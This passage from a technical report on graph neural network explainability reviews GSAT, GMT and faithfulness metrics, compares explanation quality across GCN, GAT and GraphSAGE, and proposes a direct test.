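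The second term pulls every probability towards a rate r, usually 0.7. At that rate the penalty for an edge is zero. It rises to 0.36 if GSAT always keeps the edge and to 1.20 if GSAT always drops it. The probability of an edge that doesn't help with the prediction therefore drifts towards 0.7, while that of a useful edge rises towards 1, because losing the edge at random would cause errors. Since a weight as high as 0.7 marks an unimportant edge, only the ranking of the weights is informative.

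The penalty limits how much information about the graph reaches the prediction, an idea known as the information bottleneck. Unlike GNNExplainer's size penalty, it doesn't assume that the explanation is small. GSAT also avoids a weakness of post hoc masks, because its predictor has trained on graphs with missing edges.

The randomness was essential. On one artificial dataset, GSAT's AUROC for finding the planted pattern was 0.74. It fell to 0.66 without the penalty and to 0.56 when the model used p_ij directly as the weight instead of sampling. Miao and colleagues conclude that ordinary attention, such as GAT's, may not give good explanations.

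### Does it work with GCN and GraphSAGE?

GSAT needs only node vectors and a way to weight messages, so it should be easy to attach to either model. In a GCN, the random weight α_ij could multiply each message, just as GNNExplainer's mask value does. The developers would again have to decide whether to count dropped edges in the degrees, but here the model would at least train under the rule they chose.

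Miao and colleagues did not report results for GCN or GraphSAGE. Their main backbones were GIN, which sums messages without coefficients, and PNA, which combines several aggregators, including the mean and the maximum. They also used a third backbone from earlier work for a few comparisons. The PNA results are encouraging for GraphSAGE, which uses the mean and the maximum separately. There is reason for caution about GCN because its coefficients depend on node degree. PNA normally rescales messages by degree too, but Miao and colleagues switched this off because they considered it a type of attention that might conflict with GSAT.

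Later tests have not filled this gap. For example, *B-cos GNNs* (2026) retrained GSAT for a comparison, but again with GIN and a version of GIN that uses edge features.

GSAT also gives each edge one weight for the whole graph, but explaining a node's label requires weights that depend on that node. One solution is to cut out the neighbourhood of each target node and classify it as a separate graph.

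### Results on planted explanations

Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on four kinds of graph with known explanations. BA-2Motifs and Mutag appeared in earlier sections. MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of small image regions, and the explanation is the digit. In Spurious-Motif, each graph contains one of three planted patterns, which determines its class, but in training each pattern also tends to occur with a particular type of base graph. The share of training graphs in which the pattern occurs with that type is b. The test graphs don't have this correlation, so a model that relied on the base graph does badly.

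These are the AUROCs with GIN as the backbone. The last row is for a GSAT that started from an already trained GIN.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5 | Spurious-Motif with b = 0.7 | Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.623 | 0.589 |
| PGExplainer | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.693 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
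| GraphMask | 0.925 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| GSAT | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.785 | 0.741 | 0.720 |
| GSAT, pretrained | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.837 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.836 |

The explanations did not make the models less accurate. The table gives the percentage of test graphs that each model classified correctly. Graph-SST2 consists of sentences labelled as positive or negative.

| Model | Graph-SST2 | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5 | Spurious-Motif with b = 0.7 | Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9 |
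|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 82.7 | 95.7 | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| GSAT | 83.0 | 96.2 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
| GSAT, pretrained | 82.6 | 96.2 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 39.7 |

Some of GSAT's lead over post hoc methods may reflect a better model rather than a better explanation, because GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask explained the plain GIN, while GSAT explained its own predictions. On Spurious-Motif, the plain GIN was right less than 40 per cent of the time, when guessing among three classes would give about 33 per cent. It had probably learned to rely on the base graph, so a faithful explanation of it would highlight the base graph and get a low AUROC.

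Attention weights can have a high AUROC without explaining the model's behaviour. With b = 0.9, the pretrained version ranked the edges of the planted pattern highly (AUROC 0.836) but misclassified 60 per cent of the graphs, even though the pattern alone determines the class. Either the predictor still relied on other edges, or it could not use the edges with high weights.

Miao and colleagues describe this version as fine-tuning and interpreting a pretrained model. The part that scores the edges and the part that predicts the label both start with the trained GIN's parameters, which further training then changes. They found that this almost never reduced accuracy. But the resulting attention weights come from the fine-tuned model, not the original GIN.

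### Soft weights and the multilinear extension

GSAT's probabilities describe many possible subgraphs, and it isn't obvious how to get one prediction from them. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, argue that most self-explainable models do this badly. If a model keeps each edge e independently with probability α_e, the ideal prediction is the average over all the subgraphs that could result:

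F(α) = Σ_S f(S) · Π_{e in S} α_e · Π_{e not in S} (1 − α_e)

Here f(S) is the model's output for subgraph S. If two edges have probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.4 times the output with both edges, 0.4 times the output with only the first, 0.1 times the output with only the second, and 0.1 times the output with neither. This average is the multilinear extension of f. It extends f from whole edges to fractional ones, and it is linear in each probability when the others are fixed.

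There are usually too many subgraphs to compute this average exactly. The common shortcut, which GNNExplainer also takes, is to run the model once on the average graph, with each message multiplied by its edge's probability. The result can be very different from the average output. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a message of 1 along each of two edges and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if both edges are present. If each edge has probability 0.5, both are present a quarter of the time, and the average output is 0.25. With the shortcut, the unit's input is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so its output is 0.

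Chen and colleagues prove that the shortcut fails even in a linear network with more than one layer. It fails because a walk can use the same edge twice. In the linear GCN from earlier sections, t's output is 1.55 with edge a–t and 0.278 when the edge's messages are zero. If the edge has probability 0.5, the average output is therefore 0.914. Soft weights give 0.886, because they count the walk t→a→t at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of its value, although both of its steps are present half the time.

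The gap is small in this example, but Chen and colleagues found that it grew as they added layers to GSAT. They tested one to five layers, using GIN and SGC, which is a GCN without nonlinearities. The SGC result is the closest this work comes to testing a GCN.

GSAT differs from the pure shortcut because it draws random weights in training, but its smooth approximation makes most of them fractional. An edge with a probability of 0.5 is equally likely to get any weight between 0 and 1.

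A prediction made from fractional edges may not hold for the subgraph of whole edges that the user sees, as with GNNExplainer's masks. Chen and colleagues also argue that this error misdirects training, so the model learns worse weights.

### GMT: sampling whole subgraphs

Chen and colleagues propose two versions of a new method, the Graph Multilinear Network (GMT). GMT-lin applies the learned weights in only one layer and leaves the messages in the other layers unweighted, so no walk can count the same weight twice. Applying the weights in the first layer worked best. GMT-sam samples up to 200 subgraphs, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. GMT-sam then freezes the part that scores the edges and trains a new classifier on its output.

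The largest gains were on Spurious-Motif. These are the results with GIN, including Chen and colleagues' own run of GSAT:

| Method | AUROC, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.653 | 47.5 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
| GMT-lin | 0.761 | 0.765 | 0.806 | 47.7 | 53.1 | 46.2 |
| GMT-sam | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.735 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

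On MNIST-75sp, GMT-sam raised the AUROC from 0.805 to 0.865. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT was already close to 1.

GMT-sam's gain in accuracy came from the second round of training. Without it, accuracy at b = 0.5 was 46.9 per cent, slightly below GSAT's. Chen and colleagues tried nine ways of training the new classifier, and the 60.1 per cent came from one that set the lowest edge weights to exactly zero. With the ordinary soft weights, accuracy was 47.7 per cent. This fits their argument, since even a small weight lets an irrelevant edge influence the prediction.

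The improvement in explanations is less certain. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, GSAT, when started from a trained GIN, had already reached 0.856, 0.856 and 0.836 on the same three datasets, at least as good as GMT-sam's scores. Sampling also slows training. An epoch on BA-2Motifs took about nine times as long with GMT-sam as with GSAT.

Chen and colleagues also tested node classification, the most common use of GCN and GraphSAGE, on five citation and co-authorship networks. The differences between GMT and GSAT were mostly small. On Cora, GMT-sam was 80.8 per cent accurate and GSAT 81.1. When the models kept only their explanations, GMT-sam scored 72.7 for sufficiency and GSAT 71.5, but the scores varied by about 3 points between runs. On the largest network, GMT-lin scored much lower than GSAT for sufficiency (70.4 against 85.9), although its results there varied widely.

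### Are built-in explanations faithful?

The idea of learning edge weights along with the model predates GSAT. *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020) introduced GISST, which learns importance scores for edges and features and can be attached to any graph network. In an early test of whether such explanations are faithful, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared GISST with ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN. ProtGNN and PIGNN classify a graph by its similarity to learned examples called prototypes. PIGNN builds on GCN layers, and ProtGNN can use either GCN or GAT.

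The study used two sets of molecules and two artificial datasets, and compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. On a dataset about which molecules can enter the brain, GISST did worse than the random subgraphs on all three faithfulness measures, though the differences were within the variation between runs. One version of PIGNN did much better on BA-2Motifs, where keeping only its explanation changed whether the prediction was correct for 21 per cent of the graphs, compared with 57 per cent for a random subgraph. No model was consistently faithful across the four datasets.

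Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype model may be faithful to its prototypes but lose accuracy when it translates them into nodes and edges. That doesn't explain GISST's results, because GISST has no prototypes. Their study was small and did not include GSAT.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that GSAT's explanations can fail completely. In its example, each graph contains many red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The label depends only on whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. The part of the model that selects the explanation can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to check which node it received. The predictions are perfect, but the explanation is a green or violet node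 that has nothing to do with the label.

This is possible because the selecting part is a neural network that processes the whole graph, and the explanation doesn't show how it made its selection. Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT, GMT-lin and several other models can reach the best possible accuracy with explanations like these. The proof doesn't depend on the backbone being GIN, so using GCN or GraphSAGE would not remove the problem.

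The result is consistent with a theorem by Miao and colleagues. They proved that if a subgraph determines the label and the label also determines the subgraph, apart from random noise, then that subgraph maximises GSAT's information objective. Other subgraphs can reach the same maximum. In the coloured graphs, the selected green or violet node does so because it also matches the label one to one.

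Azzolin and colleagues then trained models to give irrelevant explanations chosen in advance, such as punctuation for a sentence's sentiment or background pixels for a digit. GSAT's accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points on the four datasets, and its explanations closely matched the chosen ones. Many standard faithfulness metrics often failed to reject such explanations. The researchers also found that misleading explanations can arise in ordinary training.

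Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that training the same model with different random seeds can produce inconsistent explanations. They attribute this to redundancy, which arises when a weak penalty on the explanation's size lets the model include edges it doesn't need. Combining the explanations of several trained models reduces the problem.

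*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, a follow-up by Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), proposes training directly for faithfulness. It uses self-consistency, meaning that the model should produce the same explanation again when given only that explanation as input. For GSAT and one other model, Tai and colleagues found that most of the inconsistency came from unimportant features, while the scores of important ones were stable, which is reassuring for someone who looks only at the top of the ranking. However, self-consistency would not rule out the green and violet nodes, because a model given only one of those nodes could select it again.

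### Explaining a model or replacing it

Even if GSAT's attention weights were perfectly faithful, they would explain only the GSAT model's predictions. If a bank has used a GCN to assess loans and trains a GSAT version on the same data, the new weights would not show why the GCN rejected an applicant last year.

The two models can behave differently even though their accuracy is similar. On Graph-SST2, GIN and GSAT each misclassified about 17 per cent of the sentences. If they made their mistakes on entirely different sentences, they would disagree on about 34 per cent. Even when they agree, they may use different edges, as Tai and colleagues' results for different random seeds suggest.

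Replacing the model is enough if nobody depends on the old one. A team that is still choosing a model can pick a self-explainable one and test its explanations before using it. Replacement can also be enough for scientists who want to know which part of a molecule causes a property, since they care about the molecule rather than any particular network. Miao and colleagues designed GSAT with this kind of discovery in mind. They criticise post hoc methods for failing to find the edges that determine the true label, but this criticism is fair only if the goal is to find those edges. Someone who wants to understand a flawed model needs to see the edges it relies on, even if they are the wrong ones.

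It is not enough for auditing a deployed GCN or GraphSAGE, investigating a past decision or finding the cause of an error. On Spurious-Motif, for example, the plain GIN probably relied on the base graph, while GSAT gave higher weights to the planted pattern. An auditor who used GSAT's weights to explain the GIN would conclude that it relied on the right evidence and miss the fault.

Starting from the deployed model's parameters may keep the new model closer to it, but Miao and colleagues report accuracy, not how often the two models agree or whether they use the same edges. The auditor could instead preserve the deployed model by freezing it and training only the part that scores the edges, but the result would be a post hoc mask much like PGExplainer's.

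## What do comparisons across architectures show?

In the available comparisons, explanations of GCN or GraphSAGE have usually scored at least as well as explanations of GAT. If attention made a model easier to explain, GAT should score higher when researchers test all three in the same way. But the scores also depend on how accurate a model is and how much it relies on the graph's edges, so a higher score for one architecture doesn't always mean that its explanations are better.

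### Attention weights against gradient methods

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared attention weights with six methods based on gradients or activations. It used four architectures: GCN, GAT, MPNN (whose messages also depend on edge features) and Graph Nets (which add a vector for the whole graph).

Four of the tasks were to decide whether a molecule contains a certain chemical group or combination of groups, such as a fluoride and a carbonyl. The datasets contained every combination of present and absent groups equally often, so a model could not treat one group as a sign of another. A fifth task was to predict a solubility measure that sums known contributions from each atom. The other three were BA-Shapes, BA-Community and Tree-Grid. The ground truth consisted of nodes, so Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues averaged each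 edge's attention weights over the layers of a one-head GAT and gave half of the result to each endpoint.

Attention performed poorly, and most of the other methods also did worse on GAT. The best results came from class activation mapping (CAM) on GCN. CAM works for models that add up the final vectors of all nodes before classifying the graph:

class score = w · Σ_j h_j = Σ_j w · h_j

CAM gives node j the score w · h_j, where h_j is the node's final vector and w holds the classifier's weights for the class. Like the walk contributions, these scores add up to the output, but they cover only the last step and don't show which other nodes supplied the information in h_j. CAM also needs the pooling step, which a typical node classifier lacks. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend integrated gradients where CAM doesn't apply.

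The poor result for attention is only limited evidence against it, because they tried only the simple average of the weights and noted that a better way of using them might exist. GATT later proved to be better. They also cite a 2015 network for molecules as their "GCN", whereas this report uses the term for Kipf and Welling's network, so the result may not carry over to a model with degree-based coefficients.

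One study tested faithfulness by shuffling more and more of the training labels and checking whether the explanations became less accurate as the model did. CAM did best on GCN, MPNN and GAT in every task. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) object that the shuffling test measures the model and the explanation separately, and does not show whether the model relied on what the explanation highlights.

A second experiment is more convincing. The label depended on one chemical group, but a second group accompanied it increasingly often in training. As the models came to rely on the combination, a faithful method should have highlighted both groups. CAM and integrated gradients consistently highlighted both on GCN and MPNN.

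### Twelve explainers on eight architectures

Longa and colleagues ran a larger comparison of twelve explainers on eight architectures and six artificial datasets, but did not include attention weights as an explainer. For the two node-classification datasets, Shapes and Infection, they used GCN, mean GraphSAGE, GAT, GIN and Cheb, which collects information from several steps away in a single layer. They ranked every pair of architecture and explainer by its best-explained class, then averaged the ranks over the datasets.

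GraphSAGE with Grad-CAM ranked first for plausibility. Grad-CAM is a version of CAM that replaces the classifier's weights with gradients, so it also works for node classification. GIN with GNNExplainer ranked first for fidelity, which was measured by sufficiency alone on node tasks. Longa and colleagues conclude that GraphSAGE's explanations are closer to what a person would expect, while GIN's better capture the patterns the model uses, but this mostly restates the result and does little to explain it.

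They found Cheb the hardest to explain, which they attribute to its wider reach. Gradient methods did well on node-level tasks, perhaps because the gradient covers only the target's neighbourhood. In whole-graph classification, GCN was the easiest to explain and GIN the hardest. They note that GCN's simplicity might be the reason, although GraphSAGE and GIN are equally simple. They also suspect that the explainers are biased towards GCN, since researchers developed and tested most of them on it.

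The rankings vary too much to call any architecture explainable in general. GIN was the hardest to explain in one type of task but had the highest fidelity in the other. Within node classification, GCN had the highest plausibility on Infection and the highest fidelity on Shapes.

The study also contains little evidence about GAT. Its requirement of 95 per cent training accuracy excluded GAT from four of the six datasets and GraphSAGE from three. Infection is the only node-classification dataset on which GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT all remained. The models also differed in depth, with three layers for GCN and two for GraphSAGE on Shapes.

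### Newer benchmarks

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a like-for-like comparison in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*. They trained two-layer GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models with the same settings, then ran the same test on eight real node-classification datasets. They scored each edge by adding the sizes of the gradients with respect to its two endpoints' features.

For each target node, the test removes the top 10 per cent of the edges within two steps and records the fall in the predicted class's probability, Fid⁺. It then keeps only those edges and records the fall again, Fid⁻. The two combine into

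score = 2 · Fid⁺ · (1 − Fid⁻) / (Fid⁺ + 1 − Fid⁻)

For five of the datasets, the table shows how far this score exceeded the score for random edges, multiplied by 100. The last three datasets are a network of Wikipedia articles and two networks of products.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 11.56 | 11.25 | 30.21 |
| Citeseer | 5.43 | 3.40 | 11.97 |
| WikiCS | 23.72 | 25.82 | 51.84 |
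| Elec-Computers | 16.13 | 8.12 | 25.69 |
| Elec-Photo | 16.53 | 9.61 | 24.83 |

GraphSAGE averaged 27.23 across all eight datasets, while GCN and GAT each averaged 14 or less. Learned attention evidently did not make gradient scores more faithful, but Guo and colleagues did not test attention weights, fixed coefficients or walk contributions as explanations.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also include all three architectures, along with GIN. They instead retrain a model with a penalty for relying on nodes outside an explanation, then measure how much its accuracy improves on graphs unlike those in training. GAT showed the largest and most consistent gains, while GIN sometimes got worse.

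Zhang and colleagues compared the architectures using ground-truth explanations, not explanations taken from each model. The result therefore shows that GAT benefited most from information about which nodes mattered, not that it is the easiest to explain.

Comparing raw fidelity scores across architectures can be misleading. *LogicXGNN* (2025) explains models with logical rules. On its version of BA-Shapes, the rules reached 100 per cent fidelity for GraphSAGE and GAT, but only about 83 per cent for GCN and GIN. However, the GraphSAGE and GAT models were only 47.5 per cent accurate, against 80.5 per cent for GCN and GIN. Their perfect fidelity may mean only that they gave nearly every input the same label, which makes a model easy to imitate.

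### Can scores be compared across architectures?

Besides a model's accuracy, how much it relies on its edges also affects the scores. Suppose that removing the most important edges lowers one model's confidence by 0.1 and another's by 0.4, and that keeping only those edges leaves both predictions unchanged. Guo and colleagues' formula gives the first explanation a score of 0.18 and the second 0.57, although both consist of the most important edges. GraphSAGE's lead in their benchmark could therefore come from better explanations, a stronger reliance on neighbours, or both.

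Deleting edges has less effect on models that rely little on them, and subtracting the score for random edges doesn't correct for this. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) instead divides an explanation's faithfulness by that of a reference explanation. Using random edges as the reference removes part of the difference between models, because the random score is also smaller for models that rely little on their edges. But the ratio becomes unstable when the random score is close to zero.

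A theorem by Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, also shows how the model enters the score. They take a node and a set K of slightly altered copies of it, and measure unfaithfulness as the average difference between the model's predictions with and without the parts that the explanation leaves out. They prove that

unfaithfulness ≤ γ · (1 + |K|)/|K| · ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the change in the node's vector when the model loses those parts, and γ grows with the model's weights and the steepness of its activation functions. The same change in the vector therefore allows a larger error in a model with larger weights. The bound limits the error but doesn't rank architectures. In their experiments, random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most datasets, ahead of established explainers, so any comparison needs a random baseline.

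Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that explanations matched the ground truth less well in later training epochs, even when the model was not overfitting. Two architectures could therefore differ in how well their explanations match the ground truth simply because they need different amounts of training.

The choice of metric adds a further problem. Azzolin and colleagues show that the standard faithfulness metrics all work by changing part of the graph and measuring how much the output changes. Sufficiency tests change everything except the explanation, while necessity tests change the explanation itself. The metrics differ in which changes they allow and how they measure the effect. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, two metrics that differ in these ways can give results as far apart as the scale permits.

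They also found in practice that the ranking of GSAT and LECI, a model designed to cope with unfamiliar graphs, depended on how they altered the graphs. GSAT had the higher sufficiency, 84 to 82, when they only removed random edges, but LECI scored higher, 81 to 78, when they also swapped the rest of each graph for part of another graph. These gaps are small, but many of the gaps that papers use to rank explainers are also small.

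Another weakness of necessity metrics is that they don't penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges. In a one-layer model, for example, if the target node is at the end of a long chain, only the nearest edge can affect its prediction. An explanation containing just that edge gets the same necessity score as one containing the whole chain, because deleting either cuts the target off from its only neighbour.

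Azzolin and colleagues solve this by deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation at random. If they delete one edge, a one-edge explanation always loses the edge that matters, while a ten-edge explanation loses it only a tenth of the time. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, a standard necessity score rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

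Sufficiency is biased the other way, toward larger explanations, because they preserve more of the graph. Longa and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their node-classification results. A comparison of different models should therefore at least use explanations of the same size, as Guo and colleagues' test does.

### When perfect faithfulness is uninformative

Perfect faithfulness is not a useful goal for many ordinary graph networks. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They consider an injective network, which never gives two different neighbourhoods the same representation.

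In such a network with L layers, changing anything within L steps of the target changes the output, and changing anything further away has no effect. A strictly faithful explanation must include everything that could affect the prediction and nothing else, so the only one is the target's whole L-step neighbourhood. This neighbourhood is the same for every set of trained weights, so it gives no information about what the model has learned.

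The theorem doesn't directly cover GCN and mean GraphSAGE because they are not injective. A mean, for example, is the same for one neighbour with feature 4 as for two such neighbours. But requiring strict faithfulness causes similar trouble, since deleting almost any edge near the target changes the output of a trained GCN at least slightly. If the tester recomputes the degrees, even an edge to a node outside the neighbourhood can matter, as the edge between c and d did in the earlier example. The practical solution is to accept a small explanation that is faithful enough.

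Self-explainable models such as GSAT can avoid the problem because their classifier is meant to use only the selected subgraph. If every other edge has a weight of exactly zero, the classifier doesn't use those edges. A small explanation can then be strictly faithful, as long as changes to the rest of the graph don't alter the selection. The misleading green and violet nodes from the previous section would fail this condition, because changing the red and blue nodes changes which of the two the model selects.

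Popular self-explainable models don't fully meet these requirements. Some keep small weights on irrelevant edges, and some pool the vectors of all nodes, including those outside the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Setting small weights to exactly zero raised the faithfulness of RAGE, another self-explainable model, from 33 to 46 on a dataset of molecules. But it lowered GSAT's accuracy on an artificial dataset from 92 to 53 per cent, probably because exact zeros make training by gradient descent difficult.

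A low faithfulness score may therefore mean only that the prediction depends on many edges if the model is a GCN, but for a GSAT it means that the model isn't working as designed.

### A direct test of the transfer

A direct test would be to train a two-layer GAT, GCN and mean GraphSAGE on the same data. Cora and Infection would be a good pair, because the graph alone may predict much of what matters on Cora, while on Infection the explanation has to pick out the right neighbour. Longa and colleagues have already trained two-layer versions of all three on Infection to more than 95 per cent accuracy. GraphSAGE should use all neighbours, so that sampling doesn't add noise.

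For each target node, the tester would zero the messages along one edge at a time, in both directions and both layers, and record how much the predicted class's score falls. The coefficients and attention weights would keep their original values. This test works on all three models, unlike Shin and colleagues' change to the attention score. The tester would then repeat it, deleting each edge instead and letting the model recompute the coefficients and attention weights.

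Each explanation would be judged by how well it ranks the edges around a target, with the rank correlations averaged over targets. This way, a model that relies heavily on its edges gains no automatic advantage. The competitors would be:

- **In GAT:** GATT with the learned attention weights, and GATT with equal weights, the baseline suggested earlier.
- **In GCN and GraphSAGE:** GATT's formula with the fixed coefficients, trying several values for GraphSAGE's missing self-loop weight.
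- **In all three:** walk contributions and random scores.

Walk contributions have an advantage when messages are set to zero, because they exactly match the effect of doing so in a GCN or GraphSAGE without nonlinearities. The deletion test is a useful check on this advantage.

Finally, the tester would scramble the trained parameters, recompute all the scores and compare them with the effects measured in the trained model. Scrambling can't change the fixed coefficients, so how well they match those effects is the baseline that the other methods must exceed.

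The lack of attention in GCN and GraphSAGE would matter little if walk contributions ranked edges in those models about as well as GATT did in GAT.

Researchers have already done several parts of this:

| Part of the test | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, depth and deletion test for all three models | Guo and colleagues | Attention, fixed coefficients and walk contributions |
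| Attention scores against measured edge effects | Shin and colleagues | Equal weights as a baseline, and models without attention |
| Contributions from the forward pass | Lu and colleagues on GCN and GraphSAGE, Feng and colleagues on GCN and GAT | One test covering all three models |
| Both kinds of removal | Di Mauro and colleagues on GCN and GATv2 | GraphSAGE and node classification |
| Random parameters | Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, whose untrained models gave explanations no better than chance | GraphSAGE, and a comparison with edge effects |

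None of these studies tested fixed coefficients as an explanation of a trained GCN or GraphSAGE. This test would be the easiest to add, since computing the scores requires only the list of edges.
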